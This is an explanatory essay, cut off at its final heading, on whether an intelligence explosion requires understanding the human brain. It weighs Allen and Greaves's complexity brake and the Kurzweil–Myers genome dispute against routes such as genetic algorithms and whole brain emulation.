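# Whether a singularity requires understanding the human brain or can be reached by other routes, such as genetic algorithms

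## What a singularity is, what understanding the brain means, and how a genetic algorithm works

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines design machines better than themselves, the better machines do the same, and intelligence comes to far exceed the human level. Some writers think engineers cannot match the human brain, let alone surpass it, until scientists know how it works. Others reply that evolution produced the brain without understanding anything, and that programmers already use its method in genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm is a program that repeatedly tests candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones, and mixes and alters them to make new candidates. Such programs have produced designs that no programmer had in mind. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "singularity",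 "understanding the brain" and "requires".

### The intelligence explosion

The argument behind most uses of the word "singularity" comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined that engineers had built a machine good enough at design, for perhaps $100 million. They could then use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965) gave the better-known version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than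 not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

In 1962, the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. He did not derive the factor of two, and the claim that machines could go from human-level intelligence to well above it has needed defending ever since.

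The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity". Vinge (1993) defines it as the point at which our old models of the world stop working because something cleverer than people is driving events. He listed four ways to reach it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so together with its users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He expected it to happen between 2005 and 2030. Vinge suspected that enhancing people would be much easier than building an AI. He wrote that building up from within ourselves ought to be easier than first working out what we are and then making machines that are all of that. He seems to have assumed that the pure AI route requires working out what we are.

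The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word more broadly. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), he described a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Nearly two decades later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, he put the event at around 2045 and identified it with people merging with AI, through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud that extend their own brains. A question-and-answer page for his book *The Singularity Is Near* describes the moment when machines match and then surpass human intelligence as "just the precursor". Attaching virtual neurons to a living brain would require knowing a good deal about that brain, so defining the singularity as this merger partly settles whether it requires understanding the brain. Separately, Kurzweil expects AI itself to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain. The word is still used loosely. In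 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity was already under way, on a curve with no single tipping point.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense of the word, in which ever faster change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He placed what he took to be the core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, between the two. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion.

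An intelligence explosion differs from a gain in speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of a designer's working time, and that the designers are themselves computer programs. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the series approaches a limit four years after it began. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and says that either explosion could happen without the other. Vinge illustrated the distinction with a dog's mind run at very high speed, doubting that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

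Chalmers also defined three levels of machine intelligence that make Good's argument easier to examine. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises: there will be AI; if there is AI, there will soon be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. The dispute about brain science is mostly over how anyone could reach AI. It also concerns how to reach AI+, because emulating a brain more faithfully does not by itself make the result more intelligent than the original.

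Good's argument for the top rung assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on by halves, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. Neither neuroscience nor evolutionary search can settle whether returns diminish in that way.

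Chalmers adds that the process could begin with a system far below human level in overall intelligence, as long as it could improve itself or design better successors. He suggests that a narrower ability, such as programming, could fill the role that Good gave to intelligence as a whole. Although he grants that the human case is the clearest one we have, the machine that starts an explosion would not have to resemble a person.

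### What counts as knowing the brain

People say that science "understands" the brain, or will, and have at least three different achievements in mind.

"Understanding the brain" can mean three things. The first is knowing the principles by which the brain produces intelligence. Kurzweil meant this when he predicted that scientists would within two decades reverse-engineer the brain well enough to understand "its basic principles of operation". *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010) quotes and attacks that prediction. The second is having a detailed map of the neurons and their connections, which neuroscientists call a connectome. Such a map can contribute to a theory of how the brain works, but it is not itself a theory. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil listing scans of neural connection patterns as one of many kinds of study that help to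 find the principles. The third is building a working copy of the brain, usually called a whole brain emulation. This is a computer model of a scanned brain that simulates its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, at least approximately.

Mapping a brain, copying it and understanding how it works are separate achievements, as they are for an old radio. One technician could trace every wire and draw a complete diagram of the radio. Another could copy it part for part and receive broadcasts on the copy. Neither would need to know why a coil and a capacitor select one station and reject the rest. A physicist might know why without ever having seen that radio.

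With brains, too, having one does not guarantee the others. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft and a critic of Kurzweil's timetable, objected that a scan of the brain's state would not be enough, because a model must also capture how the brain functions. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon, who thinks that copying will work, agrees in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that a model needs detail in time as well as in space, but he expects scanning to provide both. A copy would not automatically reveal the principles either. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Kurzweil told the 2009 Singularity Summit that emulation was never the whole plan, and that engineering it would let people understand intelligence. The reporter reasonably asked whether replicating something at a very low level must reveal its higher-level structure.

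In a 1959 lecture, Good argued that people might be able to imitate intelligence without knowing accurately what it is, since it may be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. To show that someone can do a thing without being able to explain it, he recalled one of the best breaststroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent boy who could not put into words what he was doing in the water. In what follows, "understanding the brain" means knowing the principles that explain how it works.

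### Necessary, sufficient, helpful

"Requires", like "understands", can mean different things. Brain knowledge is necessary for a singularity if there is no way to reach one without it, sufficient if having it is enough, and helpful if it makes the work shorter or cheaper. It can be sufficient or helpful without being necessary. For example, a working copy of a brain might be sufficient for AI but unnecessary because another method also works. Similarly, engineers may have taken valuable ideas from neuroscience that they would eventually have found anyway. Showing that they could manage without neuroscience doesn't establish that doing so would be wise.

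Good's 1965 paper makes a strong case that understanding the brain would help in designing an ultraintelligent machine, but a weak case that it is necessary, so both camps can quote him. Near the start, he writes that designing such a machine means understanding more about "the human brain or human thought or both". That sounds like a requirement, but a modest one, since "more" is well short of a full theory and the "or" allows for someone who studies reasoning and ignores neurons. A few lines later, he adds that the designers would not have to solve every problem of meaning, because a large artificial neural network might learn meanings from reward and punishment, much as a child does. In his conclusions, he writes that analogies with the brain will "partly" suggest the design.

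AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary of Allen's case, gives three ways to obtain the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain scientifically in detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. His conclusion follows only if all three fail, and it is limited to the period before 2045. "Impossible without brain science" and "unlikely by 2045 without brain science" are different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the other. The opposing side needs a similar distinction, because a method that works in principle can be too expensive to use.

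### How a genetic algorithm works

John Holland, a researcher at the University of Michigan, invented genetic algorithms in the 1960s. According to Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996), Holland wanted to study how adaptation happens in nature and bring its mechanisms into computers. Genetic algorithms belong to a wider family of methods, here called evolutionary search, that work by variation and selection. Ingo Rechenberg developed another of these methods in Germany in the same decade, and it was used to tune the shapes of devices such as airfoils.

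The programmer begins with an encoding, a way of writing any candidate solution as a string of symbols. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that must get from the entrance of a room to the exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits can encode one move (10 for forward, 01 for left, and so on), so 200 bits can encode a route. There are about 10<sup>60</sup> such strings, far too many to try one by one.

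The next step is to define a fitness function, a rule that scores every candidate. For the robot, the programmer can measure how far from the exit it ends up after following the route. The computer then fills a starting population with random strings, scores them all, and produces a new population through three operations. Selection draws parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. Crossover cuts two parents at the same place and swaps the pieces. Mutation occasionally flips a bit. The new population replaces the old one and the cycle repeats, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

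Mitchell works through an example small enough to do by hand. It uses four strings of eight bits, each scored by its number of ones. String A is 00000110 and scores 2, B is 11101110 and scores 6, C is 00100000 and scores 1, and D is 00110100 and scores 3. The scores total 12 and average 3.

The algorithm selects parents as if by spinning a roulette wheel on which each string has a slice in proportion to its score. B gets half the wheel, D a quarter, A a sixth and C a twelfth. Four spins select B and D as the first pair and B and C as the second. By chance, A is not selected, although it outscores C. Each pair has a 70% chance of crossing over. B and D cross over after the first bit, producing 10110100 and 01101110. B and C do not cross over, so their offspring are exact copies of them. Every bit then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. In Mitchell's example two bits flip, many more than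 expected among 32, and both change from one to zero. 10110100 becomes 10110000, and the copy of B becomes 01101110.

Her example ends there, with the average up from 3 to 3.5. A second generation, with made-up spins, might go as follows. The first pair is 10110000 and 01101110, and they cross after the fourth bit to give 10111110 and 01100000. The second pair is the two copies of 01101110, which crossing over leaves unchanged. No bit mutates in either pair.

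| Population | Strings, with number of ones | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 00000110 (2), 11101110 (6), 00100000 (1), 00110100 (3) | 3.0 |
| After one generation | 10110000 (3), 01101110 (5), 00100000 (1), 01101110 (5) | 3.5 |
| After two generations | 10111110 (6), 01100000 (2), 01101110 (5), 01101110 (5) | 4.5 |

Only selection raised the average score. The parents in the first round, counting B twice, had 16 ones in total, compared with the population's 12, and the two mutations then removed 2. Crossover moves ones between strings but never adds any, which is how parents scoring 3 and 5 produced offspring scoring 6 and 2. Mutation only lowered scores here, but the search cannot finish without it, because all four starting strings end in zero and crossover cannot put a one in the last place. With four strings and these odds, a mutation will do so about once in 250 generations. Practical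 runs use populations of fifty or more, in which at least one starting string would almost certainly end in one.

A person wrote the encoding, the score, the selection rule, the population size and the odds of crossover and mutation, but not the string 10111110. That string was in neither of the earlier populations, and it came from a random start, a few spins of the wheel and a cut in the middle. The discovery is trivial, since anyone can see that the best string is eight ones. The robot is a more useful example, because the programmer can measure the distance to the exit without knowing any route that reaches it. Mitchell gives a harder example, which is to find a chain of 50 amino acids that folds into a wanted shape. With 20 amino acids to choose from at each position, there are about 10<sup>65</sup> chains. The score is an estimate of how little a chain would resist being forced into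 that shape. The programmer needs some biophysics to write that score, but doesn't need to know which chain will work.

So the programmer has to be able to recognise a good answer, which is often much easier than producing one. But recognising one can still be hard, and nobody has a scoring rule for general intelligence as obvious as a robot's distance from a door.

By the mid-1990s, Mitchell reports, many AI researchers had concluded that the rules underlying intelligence were too complex for scientists to write down, and hoped that intelligence would instead emerge from simple rules, in artificial neural networks or through simulated evolution. The claim in dispute is the strongest version of this hope, that a singularity does not require knowledge of the brain because search can find what no designer knew. People would supply an encoding, a score and enough computing power, and variation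 and selection would produce intelligence, as they produced the human brain. Someone who makes this claim can accept that neuroscience would help and that the search might take a great deal of computation. They deny that anyone must know how the brain produces intelligence before machines can match it and begin to improve themselves.

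## The view that brain science must come first

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case that a singularity requires understanding the human brain first. Their essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, as a reply to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by about 2045. They accepted that one might happen some day, but expected it to be "a very long time coming". *Existential risk from AI*, a website with maps of such arguments, quotes that phrase and much of their reasoning.

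### Software, understanding and the complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's first premise is that faster computers are not enough. Kurzweil based his dates for the singularity on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Allen and Greaves replied that this is an extrapolation, not a physical law, and that running the software of 2011 faster would not make it any smarter. People would have to write smarter programs. Their second premise is that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", as quoted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post with long extracts from both sides. They thought scientists had only begun to gain that understanding.

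The word "prior" makes this a claim about what must come first, not just about what would help. The essay also describes the required understanding in both narrow and broad terms. The foundations of cognition might be a fairly short list of principles. But when Allen and Greaves describe what Kurzweil's timetable would take, they call for a massive acceleration in understanding "every facet of the human brain". Someone could doubt that science will know every facet by 2045 and still expect it to find the principles, as Kurzweil does.

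The third premise is that the understanding will come slowly, partly because breakthroughs come at irregular intervals. AI Impacts lists their examples: long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of a connection between neurons after repeated use), the arrangement of the cortex in columns of cells, and neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to rewire itself). Some breakthroughs of this kind also force scientists to rethink what they had considered settled.

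The other reason is what Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance makes the next one harder. They argue that the brain is an extreme case because evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in it individually, and researchers find more variation the closer they look. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they contrast this with computer memory, which consists of billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, so anyone who understands one transistor understands the rest. Kling thinks the same brake operates in cancer research and macroeconomics.

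Allen's brake could slow progress without stopping it, depending on how quickly the work gets harder and how quickly researchers' tools improve. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) suggests, as an illustration, that each further 1% of improvement might be ten times as hard as the one before. Suppose also that researchers' tools double in power every year. The tools would take about 3.3 years to become ten times as powerful, so researchers would gain 1% every 3.3 years. Their understanding would grow linearly even though their tools improved exponentially. Sequencing the human genome was different because the last tenth was about as hard as the first, so better tools produced faster and faster progress. Kurzweil's exponential progress and Allen's brake could therefore both be real. The outcome depends on how quickly the difficulty grows, which neither man measured.

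In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) compares AI to space travel. While engineers went from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had supposed, so the known distance left to travel grew faster than engineers' ability to cover it. Loeb thinks neuroscience is doing the same to AI. Chips will soon hold as many transistors as a brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that one neuron does far more than one transistor. The analogy is a good one, but it also suggests an objection. Reaching the Moon didn't become harder when astronomers found distant galaxies, and new detail about neurons puts AI further off only if intelligence depends on that detail.

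Allen and Greaves did not expect either of the other two routes to the software to work by 2045. Copying a brain takes more than a scan, and they thought modellers knew little about how its parts behave and were not learning this exponentially. Cannon replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves also doubted that an equivalent could be built from scratch by then, because the programs of the day were so narrow. A program that played excellent chess could not use its skill in any other game. The best medical diagnosis programs contained immense knowledge of the human body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. They argued that AI research was not improving exponentially either, and that the complexity brake would slow it too.

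### Data and insight

Three months earlier, David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, had given a version of the third premise in *The Singularity is Far* (Linden, 2011). He accepts that data about the brain are growing exponentially and that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system, but he argues that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with gaining insight. Linden thinks insight is growing only linearly.

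Linden starts with the genome. Sequencing became exponentially faster and cheaper, and biologists learned useful things from it, such as that gene duplication is more common than they had thought and that humans have fewer genes than they had predicted. But nobody could look at the finished sequence and see how a fertilized egg becomes a newborn. The important ideas of those years, such as how chemical tags on DNA silence genes, came mostly from slow work in small laboratories. Linden makes the same point about the Allen Brain Atlas, a map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, which Paul Allen funded. He calls it a wonderful tool that has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

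Linden also doubts that Kurzweil's plan for collecting the data will work. Kurzweil wanted to send nanobots seven microns wide into the brain to observe it from inside. But brain cells have almost no space between them, and Linden compares moving a nanobot through them to driving a Volkswagen Beetle across a car park full of SUVs parked half an inch apart, with vital cables running through every gap.

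Linden expects scientists to solve the brain's mysteries eventually and dismisses the claim that a brain cannot understand itself, so he disputes only the timetable. His target is also narrower than Allen's, since he is arguing against uploading minds to computers by the 2020s or 2030s. He gives the brain-first view a good reason to expect slow neuroscience, but no reason to think that AI must wait for it. His description of progress in understanding the brain as "linear" is an expert's impression, and he does not say how he measures understanding.

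### Kurzweil's plan to reverse-engineer the brain

Kurzweil also takes the brain as his template, so he disagrees with Allen largely about speed. Kurzweil (2001) wrote *One Half of an Argument* in reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had argued that software was not improving the way hardware was. Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone would not be enough, and said people would learn to program intelligence by studying the human brain. He expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, and the software to follow around 2030.

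Kurzweil's plan is to study the brain region by region, without requiring a single theory of the whole. He describes the brain as several hundred regions, each with its own types of neuron, wiring and way of handling information. For each region, researchers would model the cells and connections, work out how the region transforms signals, write an algorithm that does the same, and check it against experiments on people and animals. His favourite example is the work of Lloyd Watts, who modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, which speech-recognition programs of the time could not do. Once engineers understood a region's algorithms, they could refine and extend them and run them on hardware much faster than neurons. This step, more than the copying, might take machines past the human level.

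In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argues that modeling the brain gets easier at higher levels of description. The equations for one real transistor are complicated, but a few formulas can describe a circuit of several hundred transistors that multiplies two numbers. By the same reasoning, he estimates that simulating what the brain's regions do would take about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, compared with 10<sup>19</sup> for a simulation that includes the fine detail inside neurons. If he is right, researchers can ignore most of the variation that worries Allen and Greaves.

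Hearing is a relatively easy case, however. One part of Watts's model, the cochlear nucleus, is among the best-understood regions of the brain, whereas Kurzweil calls the cerebral cortex the least understood. Skepticblog makes a similar point about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field in a pattern that is fairly easy to read. No similarly orderly pattern is known in the regions that handle abstract thought.

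Kurzweil replied in the same magazine to Allen's objection that accelerating returns is not a physical law. He argued that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from large numbers of unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thinks technology does too. When one technology reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, people feel pressure to find the next. This is a reasonable defence of his charts of computing power, which cover a century and several kinds of machine, but a much weaker one for brain science, where he has no comparable chart. As Myers had complained the year before, Kurzweil gives no baseline for how much scientists know about the brain and no way to measure how fast they are learning the rest.

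He is also less committed to putting brain science first than his plan suggests. In 2001 he wrote that reverse-engineering the brain was a critical source of knowledge for strong AI, but not the only route to it. In his reply to Allen he said he was looking for biologically inspired methods to "accelerate work in AI", much of which had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. On that account, brain science is helpful, perhaps very helpful, but not necessary. But he also told Lanier that nobody would get human-level intelligence by simply setting up a huge genetic algorithm, and agreed that one would get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere.

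### How much design a genome can hold

The complexity brake relies on the claim that evolution and the environment refined every circuit in the brain individually. Kurzweil replied to Allen that this was impossible, because specifying such a brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds.

His first figure can be reconstructed from the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among about 100 billion takes 37 bits, so listing the destination of every connection would take some 460 trillion bytes. The genome has three billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so carries two bits. That makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. Because much of the sequence is repetitive, he estimates that it could be compressed to about 50 million bytes without losing information. He assigns half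 of that to the brain, and those 25 million bytes equal about a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line.

Kurzweil estimated the size of the compressed genome at 23 million bytes in 2001 and at 30 to 100 million in 2005. All of these figures are millions of times too small to list the brain's wiring. He concludes that the genome specifies a modest number of patterns, which the brain repeats as it grows, and that chance and experience supply the remaining detail. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and he thinks the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times.

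PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, attacked this arithmetic in 2010 after reading a press report of a talk by Kurzweil. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," Myers wrote in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the program is the development of the organism, during which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that plays a role in the brain. By Kurzweil's reckoning, it comes to about 12 bytes of code. But its effects depend on how it interacts with other proteins in a complicated pathway, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment because they could not infer them from the sequence alone. Getting from the genome to a brain would require simulating all such interactions, in every cell, throughout development.

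Kurzweil answered that he was using the genome only to set an upper limit on how much information the brain's design could contain before the brain began to interact with its environment, and that he had never proposed to read the design off the genome. Myers rejected this too, arguing that counting the transistors in an Intel chip does not show how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it. He granted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that every pyramidal neuron (a common type of cell there) is also unique and that the differences matter. Skepticblog, mostly siding with Myers, objected that no brain exists before interaction with an environment, since the visual cortex, for example, needs visual stimulation to organise itself.

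Kurzweil has a point about information. If development follows fixed rules, the genome, those rules and outside input are together enough to specify the result, however intricate it looks. Myers and Skepticblog are right that the rules and the outside input contain a lot of information, since the rules include the chemistry of the cell and the input includes years of experience. Kurzweil accepts the point about experience and adds that AI systems can learn too.

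But a short description can be very hard to find. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi indefinitely, yet someone who saw only a page of digits from the middle would have great trouble guessing the program. The genome's size therefore limits, at most, how long an account of the brain's inborn design has to be. It is poor evidence of how many decades scientists will need to discover that design, which is what the complexity brake is about. The small genome may even strengthen the case for bypassing brain science. If a compact design plus a great deal of learning is enough for intelligence, engineers might come across a different compact design that also learns.

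### What researchers now think AI lacks

Researchers who want AI to learn from the brain now tend to make more specific claims. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), written after a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025, is the fullest recent statement of these claims. One of its lead authors is the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. According to the press report that annoyed Myers, Sejnowski had agreed that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain.

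They identify three gaps that they think developers are unlikely to close just by scaling up current methods. First, AI handles the physical world badly. They write that no existing system can crack an egg, separate the yolk and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. Second, most deployed systems stop learning when their training ends. A program that learned to classify medical images at one hospital does worse at another with different scanners, and cannot correct itself. Third, AI needs far too much energy and data.

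They propose principles from neuroscience to address each gap. Engineers should design a robot's body and controller together, since animals' brains evolved along with their bodies, and should train the robot to predict the results of its own actions. Systems should learn on several timescales at once, with signals like the brain's chemical messengers controlling when and how much they learn. Chips should compute only when something changes, as many neurons do.

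Zador and colleagues would be wrong about scaling if a robot that relied on a larger version of today's methods cooked that omelette, or if a scaled-up classifier adapted to the new scanners by itself. Their further claim, that neuroscience is the place to look for the missing ideas, is harder to refute. Someone would have to close the gaps with a new idea that didn't draw on the brain, and people would argue about whether an idea met that condition. Zador and colleagues trace even the attention mechanism in today's language models to a principle of the cortex. They also admit that one theory they draw on, that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and passes on only the errors, is still in dispute among neuroscientists. They write that scaling may well go on producing gains, and that they are preparing for the day when the current approach reaches its limits, "in three years or in fifteen".

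The neuroscientist Blake Richards contributed to an earlier report with the same title, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). He lists AI's weaknesses as energy inefficiency, lack of autonomy and the difficulty of interpreting large networks. His view would be mistaken if engineers overcame all three without help from neuroscience. He argues that brains and AI both have to solve problems such as credit assignment (working out which parts of a system deserve the credit or blame for a result), just as birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction. The comparison supports studying brains but doesn't show that it is necessary, because aircraft designers could learn about lift in a wind tunnel.

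*The brain as a blueprint*, a 2025 survey, offers another list of candidates, including a form of learning in which connections change according to what was active within seconds of an important event, small circuits of neurons that inhibit other neurons, and computation with rhythmic brain activity. These are easy to test, at least in principle, by building networks with and without them and comparing the results. If the additions brought no advantage, AI would not be missing much. The survey also states that the current state of neuroscience limits progress on biologically plausible algorithms. That is surely true, but the limit applies only to algorithms meant to be biologically plausible.

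Adam Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the key to how the brain learns is its reward functions, the signals that define success, rather than its architecture. He made this case in December 2025 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He connects reward functions with the brain's ability to learn so much from so little, and with the puzzle of how a genome can encode a reward for something abstract, such as being liked. It would be evidence against his view if a model with a plain objective, such as predicting the next word, learned as much as a child does from as little experience.

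### The claim that AI would be slow anyway

None of these researchers argues, as Allen and Greaves did, that the software for a singularity must wait for a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Even if each of Allen and Greaves's three routes is unlikely to work by 2045, it does not follow that all three will probably fail. If understanding the brain, copying it and building AI from scratch each had an independent one-in-five chance of succeeding by then, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 49%.

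Allen and Greaves could answer that the chances are not independent, because the same brake slows all three. But that answer depends heavily on their claim that the brake slows AI research, and they give little support for it. They expected a brake in neuroscience because evolution had shaped each circuit separately. Software engineers, however, can choose designs with simple, repeated parts and drop a design that becomes too complicated to work with.

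AI Impacts found too little in the essay to judge its claims about the pace of either field, and noted that people with at least as much expertise as Allen and Greaves disagreed with them. Judging the claims would require comparable measures of how much each field had achieved and how fast it was moving. Phrases such as "slow" and "a long way to go" are too vague to yield a date. The chess and medical programs showed how narrow AI was in 2011, but not how fast it was improving. Zador and colleagues, who want much more brain research, acknowledge that language models now pass professional examinations, write working code and solve open problems in mathematics. These models may still lack something that an intelligence explosion needs, but developers built them without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought had to come first.

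## The view that a brain can be copied without being understood

Allen and Greaves treated copying a brain and understanding one as separate routes to AI, and thought neither was likely to succeed by 2045. Other writers think copying could remove the need to wait for brain science, because people can often copy things they cannot explain.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers set out the argument in three premises and a conclusion:

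1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate that machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something stops them, there will be AI before long.

By "machine" he means a system of parts that interact according to laws, as every other organ appears to be. "Before long" means within centuries. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention might stop people. The conclusion covers only human-level AI.

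Philosophers have attacked all three premises. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems that people are more than machines. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computer could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that even if they are right, the brain could be a mechanism of some other kind. Penrose, for example, thinks it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. In that case, engineers could build a machine that uses those processes too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that a perfect emulation might still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

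The second premise matters most for the dispute about brain science, and Chalmers supports it in two ways. First, computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so in principle they could simulate a brain particle by particle. That would require physics and no neuroscience, but an impractical amount of computing. Second, people are steadily getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. This route is more realistic, but it depends on that understanding continuing to grow. Chalmers makes a good case that emulation is possible, but he doesn't show that anyone could do it without knowing how brains work.

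Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, made the stronger claim that people can copy a brain without understanding it. He accepted Linden's view that knowledge of the brain grows only linearly, but denied that this matters. He wrote that people ride bicycles without knowing the physics, and that if they can reverse-engineer a genetic sequence, it will likewise work like a natural one whether or not anyone knows why. Three months later, in his reply to Allen, Cannon added that the resolution of brain scans was improving exponentially. He expected people to be able to model human brains this century, unless experts had underestimated the necessary detail by many orders of magnitude.

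The genetic example supports his argument less than it seems to. A copied gene works because someone puts it into a living cell, and the cell's chemistry carries out the remaining steps. A brain model in a computer has no such chemistry, so its programmers have to specify how each neuron responds to its inputs, which they cannot learn from a picture of the neuron.

This is close to Allen's point that a scan of the brain's state leaves out its function. Cannon expected scans to capture both, and pointed to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in a living brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, judge that fMRI is too coarse in both space and time to pick out single neurons. The methods that can are invasive, and none has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at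 once. The most complete recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of a worm's neurons.

### From a dead brain to a running program

The most careful version of the copying view came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) proposed that emulating a brain would require a database of its parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the whole system. For example, if rhythmic activity turned out to be essential to thought, a correct model of the neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders did not know about it.

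The work has five steps, which need very different amounts of theory.

| Step | What happens | Theory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Technicians treat a dead brain with chemicals so that its fine structure survives | Some: which structures and molecules matter |
| Scan | Machines cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope | Little |
| Trace | Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, and people correct the errors | Little: how to recognise neurons and synapses |
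| Assign behaviour | Modellers decide how each neuron and synapse responds to signals and changes with experience | A great deal: how neurons and synapses work |
| Simulate | A computer runs the model with a simulated body and surroundings | Some: how the body works, and how to tell whether the copy is right |

How much theory is needed also depends on how detailed the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. At level 4, the model includes neurons that fire and synapses that change. Level 5 adds the ion channels and currents that make neurons fire, and level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in each compartment of a cell. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants expected that a model somewhere between levels 4 and 6 would be enough. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a human brain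 would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at level 4, 10<sup>22</sup> at level 5 and 10<sup>25</sup> at level 6. Tracking individual molecules would take 10<sup>43</sup>.

Knowledge and computing power can therefore partly replace each other. A modeller who knows exactly what a synapse does can use a short formula for it, while one who doesn't know has to simulate the chemistry and hope that it produces the right behaviour.

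Emulating a brain at any level above its particles assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that the finer details affect the larger behaviour only in ways that a simpler rule can capture. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict one without following its atoms, but turbulent fluids lack it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation may be infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect. An essay in The New Atlantis objects that emulators must first decide what the mind's basic functional unit is and which physical properties are irrelevant to it, so even copying a brain requires some understanding of it.

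Sandberg and Bostrom largely agree. They write that emulation needs some functional understanding, including broad knowledge of low-level processes and enough knowledge of higher-level ones to test the result. They claim only that this understanding falls far short of a full theory, which is more modest and more plausible than Cannon's claim.

### The worm

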